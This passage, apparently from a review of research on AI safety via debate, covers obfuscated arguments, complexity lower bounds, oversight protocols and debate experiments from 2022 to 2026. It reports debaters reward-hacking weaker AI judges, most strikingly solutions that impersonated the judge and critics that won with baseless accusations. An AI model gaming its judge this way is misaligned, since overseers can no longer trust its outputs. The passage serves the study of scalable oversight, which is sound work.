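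The distinction between usefulness and safety is of limited practical help when a question has no stable argument, because the protocol may then give Alice no reason to prefer the true answer. A developer who needs an answer has to supervise her in some other way. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't address.

According to Barnes, a fuller solution would accept a long, unstable argument if the debaters would quickly know which branch contained a flaw, and reject it if they wouldn't. Even this would not cover the parts of a model's knowledge for which it has no human-readable argument.

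Prover-estimator debate has had little practical testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play it on questions about long reading passages, with larger models replacing the human judge. The debaters settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, and did not learn to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. Their experiment is weak evidence against the protocol, because the model was very small and they trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, not to win the zero-sum game that the theorem describes.

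## What has been proved about the limits of debate

Under prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice can receive almost no reward for a long argument that a single error would overturn. In October 2026, Li and colleagues showed that better rules would not help her much. They designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, then proved that no protocol can settle such arguments with substantially less work if it can only ask people for verdicts. The work required depends on ρ, which measures how easily hidden errors can change the verdict on the main claim.

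### How well an argument can hide a lie

In one of their examples, an AI system called Alice has written a quantitative social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The debaters and the judge agree to accept the assumption if a majority of the published studies support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, and Alice says 66 support it.

If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 studies support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking one she is wrong about, even if he knows nothing about the studies. If Alice claims only 50 supporting studies, she may be wrong about just one of them, and Bob's chance falls to 2%. If the rule is that all 99 studies must support the assumption, his chance is about 1%.

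Fractional block sensitivity is one divided by the best chance Bob can guarantee himself. Under the majority rule, it is about 4 when Alice claims 66 studies and 50 when she claims 50. Under the AND rule, which requires all the studies to agree, it is 99.

In general, a sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the verdict on the main claim. When she claims 66 studies, any 17 of those form a sensitive block. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17 and the others a weight of zero, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

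If Alice is lying, she wants to choose at random which sensitive block to lie about, so that no single subclaim is likely to be false. Her best choice is to pick 17 of the 66 studies at random, which makes each one false with probability 17/66. This equals the chance that Bob can guarantee himself, so neither side can do better. A standard theorem about such optimisation problems implies that the two numbers always match.

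The mathematics is older than debate research. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Aaronson (2008) studied a verifier who has a purported copy of a hidden string and wants to confirm the value of some function of the string. He asked how many positions of the real string the verifier has to look up. An AI debate has the same structure, with Alice's answers as the purported copy and human judgments as the real string.

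### A protocol that lets Bob pick at random

The new protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She divides the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into the answer she has already given, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her argument. If it is above a fixed limit ρ, she loses.
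4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to his weights. It becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
5. After d rounds, a human judges the current claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, but she passes the checks in steps 2 and 3. Correcting the subclaims she answered wrongly would change the verdict to the correct one, so those subclaims form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one that she answered wrongly.

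If he does, Alice must defend another wrong answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. The probability that she is still defending a wrong answer after d rounds, at which point the human catches her, is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ, or ρ⁻ᵈ.

An honest Alice never loses if she can answer every subclaim correctly and keep her argument within the limit. A developer can therefore reject Alice's answer after a single loss, and can repeat the debate until a dishonest Alice would almost certainly have lost at least once.

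These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question separately, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so each does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they have not trained any models with the method.

Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote, because all the supporting studies play the same role, but it could be hard for a complicated rule. There are more than a quadrillion ways to choose 17 studies out of 66, and in principle each is a separate constraint on his weights. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple.

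### What it costs to catch a lie

If Alice hides her lie as well as possible, Bob needs ρᵈ runs on average to catch it. The table gives this number for three rounds with 99 subclaims per round.

| Alice's answers | Rule | ρ | Runs needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 true | majority | about 2 | 8 |
| 66 of 99 true | majority | about 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 true | majority | 50 | 125,000 |
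| 99 of 99 true | all must be true | 99 | 970,299 |

A full tree of this size has 970,299 leaves, so for a purely conjunctive argument the protocol saves nothing over checking every leaf. When Alice claims two thirds of the subclaims at every level, 64 runs replace almost a million checks. A developer needs 293 runs for a 99% chance of catching her.

The number of runs also grows quickly with depth. With ρ at 4, ten rounds would take about a million runs on average. That is far less work than checking all of the full tree's roughly 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves, but few developers would run a million debates to settle one question.

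Barnes and Christiano's logic example uses a conjunction of two subclaims at every level, so ρ is 2. After ten levels, Bob needs 1,024 runs on average to reach the false leaf, which saves nothing over checking all 1,024 leaves. Rearranging the tree doesn't help, since ρ becomes 1,024 if Alice puts all the leaves into a single round.

A developer could set the limit below 2, but this would ban every conjunction, including those in honest proofs. Li and colleagues describe setting the limit as a trade-off between the arguments a developer is willing to hear and the computation needed to check them. They think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong.

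### Why no protocol of this kind can do better

Li and colleagues proved that no search rule can do much better than random guessing. Their lower bound holds even when Bob and the judge cooperate, see the whole argument tree, and can ask Alice anything they like. The only limit is on how many leaf claims they can check against human judgment.

Suppose Bob and the judge can check 20 of the 1,024 leaves in a conjunctive tree. First suppose a human would confirm every leaf, so the main claim is true. However Bob and the judge choose their 20 leaves, at least one leaf has at most a 20/1,024 chance, or about 2%, of being checked. Now suppose a human would reject that leaf and confirm all the others. The main claim is false, but if Alice says the same things as before, Bob and the judge notice no difference unless they check that leaf. At least 98% of the time, they reach the same verdict as when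 the claim was true.

The general theorem covers any tree in which every step has sensitivity at least ρ. With m checks, the probability of accepting a true claim can exceed the probability of accepting some false one by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 99% of the time in both cases, Bob and the judge need at least 0.98 × ρᵈ checks, which is 1,004 of the 1,024 leaves. The number of checks the new protocol needs is therefore close to the minimum possible.

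This part also has a precedent in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), in which Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan studied how measures like fractional block sensitivity behave when functions are nested inside each other. Li and colleagues note that this theory already gives the same bound for trees with independent leaves. Their theorem adapts it to a debate, where an untrusted Alice can talk to the people checking her.

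The bound assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If they all contained the same one, a single answer would settle them. Real arguments often use one fact several times, so some of them will be easier to check. The theorem also concerns a particular tree. If Alice can replace a messy argument from forces with a compact one from energy, the work needed to check the messy one no longer matters.

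More importantly, the proof assumes no particular pattern in human verdicts, so whichever leaves Bob suspects, some pattern puts the flaw elsewhere. The bound therefore rules out a protocol that guarantees success without knowledge of the subject, but a Bob who understands floating bodies might still quickly see which claim about an iceberg is wrong.

### The judge's effort and the debaters' effort

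The bound of 1,004 covers all the checks that Bob and the judge make together, including Bob's predictions of what a person would say about every leaf. It therefore doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, in which a human judges only a handful of steps however long the argument is.

Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could settle any of their trees with one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree, which has almost a million leaves when each claim has 99 subclaims. Over 293 runs of the new protocol, Alice answers at most about 87,000 subclaims in total, and Bob needs to answer none. But each run that reaches the last round needs a human verdict, so the new protocol requires more human work and less AI work than doubly-efficient debate.

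Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's effort separately. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and transcript, to reach the correct verdict. Their main protocol resembles doubly-efficient debate, but every step of Alice's computation produces a single bit. The judge reads the number of the step that Bob disputes, its output bit and its two input bits.

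Identifying one step in a million-step computation takes about 20 bits, so the judge reads about 23 bits in total. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a protocol like this exists for essentially every problem debate can decide in principle, and that the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

They say a judge needs about 20 queries for a million-bit question, whatever the problem. This is the right order of magnitude, but the exact number depends on how long the debate takes to score. If scoring takes as many steps as the cube of the question's length, their formula gives about 63. If the answer depends on every bit of such a question, the judge must read at least 20 bits. A judge who uses random numbers and accepts being wrong a third of the time must still read at least 17.

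These results don't make obfuscated arguments easier to handle, because the proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, Bob always knows which step to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with judgments that come from a person rather than a known formula. The difficulty of obfuscated arguments is therefore in finding the flaw, not in human reading time, and the lower bound of Li and colleagues sets a minimum on the work Bob must do to find it.

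### Why theorists treat people as black boxes

Li and colleagues conclude that theorists can extend debate to more problems only by dropping the assumption of black-box access to human judgment, which all earlier theoretical work shares. Under this assumption, a protocol can obtain a person's verdict but no information about how the person reaches it.

For problems that don't involve human judgment, theorists can expose a single hidden error by turning logic into arithmetic. "Yes" becomes 1, "no" becomes 0, and "x and y" becomes x times y. Suppose one rule accepts only if the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions are all "yes", and another rule never accepts. The rules disagree on just one of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so a judge who tries a few sets at random will almost certainly miss the difference.

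In arithmetic, the rule that needs twenty "yes" answers becomes a product of twenty numbers, and the rule that never accepts becomes zero. The judge can now try numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, the judge can pick twenty whole numbers at random between 0 and 1,000,002 and multiply them, using remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003. The product is zero only if one of the twenty numbers is zero, which has a probability of about 0.002%. One random test therefore almost certainly distinguishes the two rules, even though they differ on only one of about a million combinations of yes/no answers.

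A judge could use such a test against obfuscated arguments if human judgment were a formula, but a person can only judge real cases. For example, a computer stores a study as a string of ones and zeros, and a person can read the study and say whether it is flawed. If some of the ones are changed to 48,213, the string no longer represents a study that a person could judge.

An oracle is a black box that everyone in a protocol can consult, and a result relativizes if it remains true whatever the oracle is. The theorem that one powerful adviser can convince a weak judge of any answer in PSPACE does not relativize, because its proof uses the arithmetic trick. The version with two debaters does, because their game still works if the judge has to ask an oracle to score the final position.

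This is the main theoretical reason for having two debaters. Chen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The rule also covers laboratory experiments and web searches, since a protocol can request their results but can't give them impossible inputs.

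Li and colleagues doubt that theorists could adapt the arithmetic trick to people, because that would require reading the "code" behind human judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would be enough. They also suggest that a protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, given that Bob can solve the same problems she can. The test in which Bob gives a copy of Alice a planted factoring question is a small step in that direction.

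### Checking a single AI system

Debate requires one of the two systems to argue honestly and well. A developer who can trust neither would prefer to check one system directly, but this is impossible in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that, when computations use an oracle that gives random answers, no single adviser can prove the result of every such computation to a judge who does much less work than the computation.

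Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a computation that queries the oracle many times and depends on every answer being right. The judge would have to check them all. This is another conjunctive argument, so the same weakness limits both debate and protocols with one system.

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues got round the impossibility result by limiting the computations. One of their protocols for robust computations, whose results survive a fraction ε of wrong answers from the oracle, has three steps:

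1. Alice does the whole task and records every question to the oracle and every answer. She sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the list, which prevents her from changing the list later.
2. She proves that the answers on the list lead to her conclusion. Ordinary cryptographic proofs work here because this step doesn't consult the oracle.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

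If her conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of her answers must be wrong. If ε is 1% and the judge checks 200 answers, the chance of missing every wrong one is at most about 13%. Repeating the protocol reduces this chance further.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes and an important result should not depend on one person's answer. They suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but not against a lying Alice, who chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps all being correct, and one person judges each step. Alice can overturn the conclusion by falsifying one of the ten answers, or 10%. If 101 people judge each step, she has to falsify only 51 of the 1,010 answers,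 or about 5%, so the extra people make the argument less robust by this measure.

The judge also needs a description of the whole computation before the protocol starts. This works for a fixed procedure, such as applying a checklist to thousands of documents. For an open-ended research project, nobody may be able to write the procedure down, and Chen and colleagues leave that case open. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice can construct her argument during the debate.

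The protocol by Chen and colleagues for oracles that follow a simple algebraic formula doesn't need robustness, and the judge needs to ask only one question, at a randomly chosen point. Any finite database can be extended to such a formula, as long as whoever runs the database will answer questions about entries that don't exist. A person can't answer those questions, for the same reason that a person can't judge a study full of numbers like 48,213.

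*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work needed to check robust computations by using the developer's control of Alice's computer. The judge can ask her about one entry on the list, restore her to a saved state, and ask about another. She can't adapt her answers to earlier questions because she doesn't remember them, as in the cross-examination that the OpenAI team used. The guarantee fails if she can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

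The protocol uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues count as an advantage now that AI systems are finding weaknesses in assumptions that cryptographers rely on. They tested it on artificial computations that consult an image classifier like the one in the first debate experiment. The largest used the classifier about 67 million times, but the judge needed a median of about 76 checks. The judge saved time only on computations that used the classifier more than about seven million times. The experiment shows that the protocol is practical at that scale, but it doesn't show how many real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues designed the computations to be robust.

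Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, removed the need for both robustness and an honest opponent by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. Alice can't forge a signature, so she can't invent answers, but she has to collect a signed answer to every oracle query in the computation. This takes little effort if the oracle is a database. If the oracle is a person, the protocol saves the judge's time, but someone else has to spend time making every judgment.

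Their main result is a proof that debate cannot in general convince a judge while keeping the evidence secret. For example, a drug company can't have an outside laboratory confirm how a molecule behaves without handing over the molecule. A debater may also reveal more than it needs to, because *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that it can often choose among several truthful ways to win.

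### When the judge makes mistakes

The protocol of Li and colleagues treats human verdicts as correct by definition. This matters because a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. If people misjudge 1% of leaves at random, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 293 runs.

The developer could count losses instead. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs, while a liar would lose at least 2.5% when ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence takes roughly 1,500 runs, and the developer has to know the human error rate in advance.

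Mistakes can do more damage during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn how the judge decides from one verdict at a time. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, a few wrong labels do limited harm. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about 1%.

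For debate, Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes in total if every verdict is correct, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. The number d can be arbitrarily large. If d is 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong on roughly 10% of questions, however long they train. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that this happens with real questions.

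They also found problems that two debaters can never learn when they oppose each other, but can learn after a fixed number of mistakes when they cooperate. The completeness and soundness theorems show that good strategies exist for a given judge, but theorists have only begun to study whether training finds those strategies.

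## Whether later experiments have met the problem

Li and colleagues' lower bounds describe the worst case, in which a dishonest debater can put a flaw wherever nobody will look. Real debaters may not be that good at hiding flaws. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes gave two reasons why obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice.

First, the recipe for building obfuscated arguments may not work for arbitrary claims. Second, nearly everything honest debaters know may have a compact and stable argument behind it, in which case they can win by giving that argument. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing a translation, but accepted that they might be rare.

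Barnes also conceded that the honest debaters in the original experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. For example, there are at least three ways to show that the water level stays the same when an ordinary iceberg melts in a full, straight-sided bath. One compares the weight of the ice with the weight of the water it pushes aside. Another uses the pressure on the bottom of the bath, which has to support the same total weight before and after, and so needs the same depth of water. The third is an experiment anyone can do, melting an ice cube in a full glass. If any two of these are enough to convince the judge, a hidden error in one can't change the verdict.

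An experiment can test these hopes only if its debates make obfuscation possible. The answer has to depend on more steps than the honest debater can check, and the dishonest debater has to be trying to win with a false answer. The experimenters also need to record whether the honest debater found the flaw, because judges choose wrong answers for many other reasons.

### Debates about a hidden story

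Most of the experiments between 2022 and 2024 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Julian Michael, who led one of these experiments, describes the usual design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it.

Parrish and colleagues ran the first of the later experiments in 2022, with people as debaters and judges and only one or two turns per debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the debates didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

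Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023, after hiring half of New York University's debate team. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The advantage did not appear when GPT-4 replaced the strong human debaters.

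In 2024 Khan and colleagues found, in experiments with language models, that judges got better at finding the truth as the debaters got better at winning. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, but Michael points out that the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

Two other teams trained their debaters. A fall 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes debates between copies of its model Claude 2. Earlier attempts had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents or stay coherent over several rounds, so each debater wrote only an opening statement. Training raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge who saw no arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models through self-play. Judge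 accuracy improved by about 4%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

None of these experiments gave debaters much opportunity to make an obfuscated argument. An honest debater who has read the story can often quote a sentence that contradicts the false answer. Some questions concern a character's motives or the story as a whole, and no single sentence settles them. Even then, a story of 8,000 words has only about 500 sentences, and a language model can read them all, so the search is never too large for the honest debater to finish.

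Anthropic's plan included a defence against obfuscation. A debate could end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, so the judge would not have to rule on a long argument nobody could assess. The experiments didn't test this rule, because the judge always chose between two answers. The rule would also have the drawback that Barnes and Christiano were worried about, since an honest debater with a long argument would get no verdict either.

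### When the judge can see the whole problem

A second study from 2024, by Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind, included many tasks with no hidden text. Strong models debated questions in mathematics, coding, logic and science, with a weaker model as the judge. The gains over consultancy were smaller than in the QuALITY experiments, and Michael says debate showed no benefit on the closed-book science and general knowledge questions.

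These questions could have produced obfuscated arguments. A wrong solution to a physics or mathematics problem may have its mistake in any of a dozen steps, as in the debates of 2020. But a weak result has several possible causes, and Michael concluded from this period that models weren't very good at either judging or debating. Judge accuracy can't show whether the honest debater failed to find a flaw, explained it badly, or explained it well to a judge who didn't understand.

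In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at when a critic helps. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a copy of it could agree or disagree, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and filling in a grid.

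The judges' scores ranged from 0 to 100 and gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by about 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, although a simpler prompt cut the gain for one of these pairs to 7 points. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Where debate worked, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

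The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. In a later paper with a new mathematics task, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the condition in terms of the judge's ability, which has to be above some threshold.

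In these tasks, a critic who has found a mistake can easily prove it, because one input that makes a program fail refutes the program, and one square that breaks the rule refutes a grid. The proposer was also trying to solve the problem and was not told to defend a false answer. Elasky and colleagues treated obfuscated arguments as a concern of the theoretical protocols and did not set out to test for them.

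Their method could be adapted to do so, because they recorded whether the critic agreed with each solution before the speeches began. Researchers could take the cases where the critic correctly disagreed and check whether its speech named a real fault. The share of speeches that didn't would roughly measure how often a debater detects that an argument is wrong but can't locate the fault.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

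Kenton and colleagues tested debate in training. One model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, played both Alice, who solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether Alice's final answer was right, and its verdicts were the main source of reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

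When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to exploit the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob as critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The two-point gain with Bob is small, but the stability matters more when developers have no correct answers they could use to decide when to stop training.

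Long mathematical solutions suit obfuscation because one wrong step can spoil the result. But in this design the judge model could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so it could often reject a wrong answer without finding the mistake in Alice's reasoning. A judge in the 2020 experiments could not do that, because they knew no physics.

One of the smaller experiments came closer to the problem. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

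An obfuscated argument would produce this kind of gap between knowing that a solution is wrong and being able to show it. Kenton and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, either a judge that was hard to persuade or unreliable feedback. The second task was also broader than finding flaws, since Bob also had to persuade the judge that correct solutions were correct. The result therefore isn't evidence of obfuscation, but the transcripts would be a good place to look for it. If Bob usually identified the flawed step and the judge ignored him, the judge was at fault. If he knew the answer was wrong but identified the wrong step as the flaw, the problem was closer to the one Barnes and Christiano described.

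In the main experiment, Bob hacked the judge too. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right, so the researchers had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that he still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

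They accept that Bob may lie, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. A very hostile critic might make her more careful. But they worry that limiting Bob's words also prevents him from explaining subtle mistakes. When the judge believed Bob's baseless accusations, honest solutions lost. Barnes and Christiano had feared this outcome if judges became wary of obfuscated arguments. Here it happened without any obfuscated argument, because long critiques easily impressed the judge.

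Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The starting model had already nearly mastered the questions, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. A model that can solve almost every problem needs little help from a critic, so this experiment was also poorly suited to finding hidden flaws.

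### Many critiques of the same solution

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied a cheaper substitute for training. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They could then simulate a more skilful debater by giving more weight to the statements that did best with the judge. Each problem took about 52,500 model responses and cost about $500, so they used only 28 in their main experiments. The problems involved programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

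Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of average ones made no clear difference. A reply from the proposer helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

The second result seems to bear on obfuscation, because if flaws were hard to find but some critics found them, the best of many critiques should do better than a typical one. But a critic's skill makes no difference when every critic can find the flaw, or when none can. Arcadia's researchers suggest that their questions may have been too easy, or their proposers too weak, for a better critic to matter. The statistical uncertainty was also too large to rule out a small benefit from better critics.

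One limitation they report resembles a failed search for flaws. To save money, they turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic had to look for mistakes in front of the judge. It often announced several flaws, realised they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to doubt it. A critic with time to think in private could have made a single correct objection. Private reasoning wouldn't help against a truly obfuscated argument, because the critic would still run out of time before finding the flaw.

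All of these debates covered a whole solution at once. The group's next steps include testing tasks that are harder to verify and protocols that split a problem into subclaims. Obfuscation first appeared in protocols that split problems this way.

Guan and Hou had already tried such a protocol when they trained small models to play prover-estimator debate. Their prover often broke a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it. In a sample debate, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it had access to the passage. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

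Guan and Hou say they didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They also kept the argument trees shallow to save computing power, which excluded the long chains of dependent subclaims where they would expect the problem. They recommend testing for obfuscation only after models can learn to play the game, since a dishonest debater must be able to write a coherent decomposition before it can write a deceptive one.

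### People as judges in 2026

Two studies from October 2026 again used human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

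Among people who judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve with consultancy. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was a useful but imperfect signal. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, counting everyone who read these debates, including those who later discussed them in groups.

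AI judges did less well than people overall. With no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The people had more to learn from the debates because the models already knew most of the answers.

These debates show that arguments can correct false beliefs, but they offer little opportunity for obfuscation. An encyclopedia could settle whether supersonic airliners carried passengers, but the judges didn't have one, and each debater had only 300 words. A dishonest debater doesn't need a long argument with a hidden flaw when they can just invent a fact.

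Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, avoided invented facts. They used short detective stories with known culprits and gave both AI debaters the same evidence. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add logical fallacies or return to facts introduced early on. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose which suspect they thought was guilty.

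The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. The results may overstate how well these techniques work in general, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

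Obfuscated arguments are long and may be full of technical terms, and both features may persuade human judges even when the flaw is easy to find. To measure the effect of obfuscation separately, an experiment would need a second set of arguments that are just as long and technical but contain a flaw the honest debater knows. If judges did equally badly with both sets, obfuscation would not explain their errors.

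### What a better test would need

Irving agreed with Barnes's 2025 comment and added that the experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought this had led to too little empirical work on the details. "Underpowered" usually means that an experiment has too few participants to detect an effect, and this is true of some of the later work too. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report for people who judged a debate alone are consistent with a group of 92. The margin of error for a group of that size is about ten percentage points, so the experiment would not have revealed obfuscation that decided one debate in twenty.

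More debates of the same kind would not solve the problem. Elasky and colleagues used almost a thousand programming problems, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges. But these experiments lacked a dishonest debater with both the skill and the opportunity to hide a flaw from an equally capable opponent. The absence of obfuscated arguments from their reported results is therefore only weak evidence that such arguments are rare, and no evidence that they are common.

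Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. Barnes also wanted the experiments to aim for the correct answer "with very high reliability", as the 2019 team did, instead of the usual goal of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. Showing such an improvement requires many examples, Barnes argued, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

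Showing that debate makes judges highly reliable can take far fewer debates than detecting a small improvement. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time without debate and 80% with it. An experiment needs roughly 1,100 verdicts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if judges get 29 out of 29 debates right, a team can conclude with 95% confidence that they would be right more than 90% of the time on similar questions. The team could spend a day on each of those debates. If judges get a few wrong, it can read those debates and work out why, which is how the OpenAI team found the problem.

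Researchers also need better questions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems, with notes on where the flaws are. It lists obfuscated arguments among the pressures that could lead debaters to make dubious claims as questions get harder. If judges become less accurate on hard questions, the notes can help researchers tell whether the debaters are still identifying real flaws or are persuading judges with specious arguments.

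Such a collection could also show how often a debater who knows that a solution is wrong fails to find the flaw, but not whether a debater can create hard-to-find flaws on demand. Testing that would require building arguments with the 2020 recipe and giving them to opponents who haven't seen them. In 2025 Irving said he and his colleagues hoped to build more datasets that test for obfuscation and to run more experiments with people.

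Pfau suggested a way to test Barnes's second hope, that honest debaters can usually find a stable argument. Debaters would argue over whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only they would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic doesn't settle the matter. The honest debater has to argue from taste, by explaining which proof a textbook author would find natural. The experimenters would have to forbid quotations, or the honest debater could show the judge the page. Pfau meant such questions to stand in for research advice in general, and was unsure what independent evidence about them would look like.

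Informative experiments with AI debaters may have to wait until models debate better. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns. People, by contrast, can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He concluded that current experiments don't show how debate between superintelligent systems would go, and that some known obstacles go unstudied partly because they don't appear at the current scale.

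Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. Elasky and colleagues found that removing every speech after the opening statements made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from Alice helped only when they had weakened the judge. But one good objection may be all that a programming or mathematics problem needs, which would also explain these results. Longer debates on questions that can't be checked quickly would help distinguish the two explanations.

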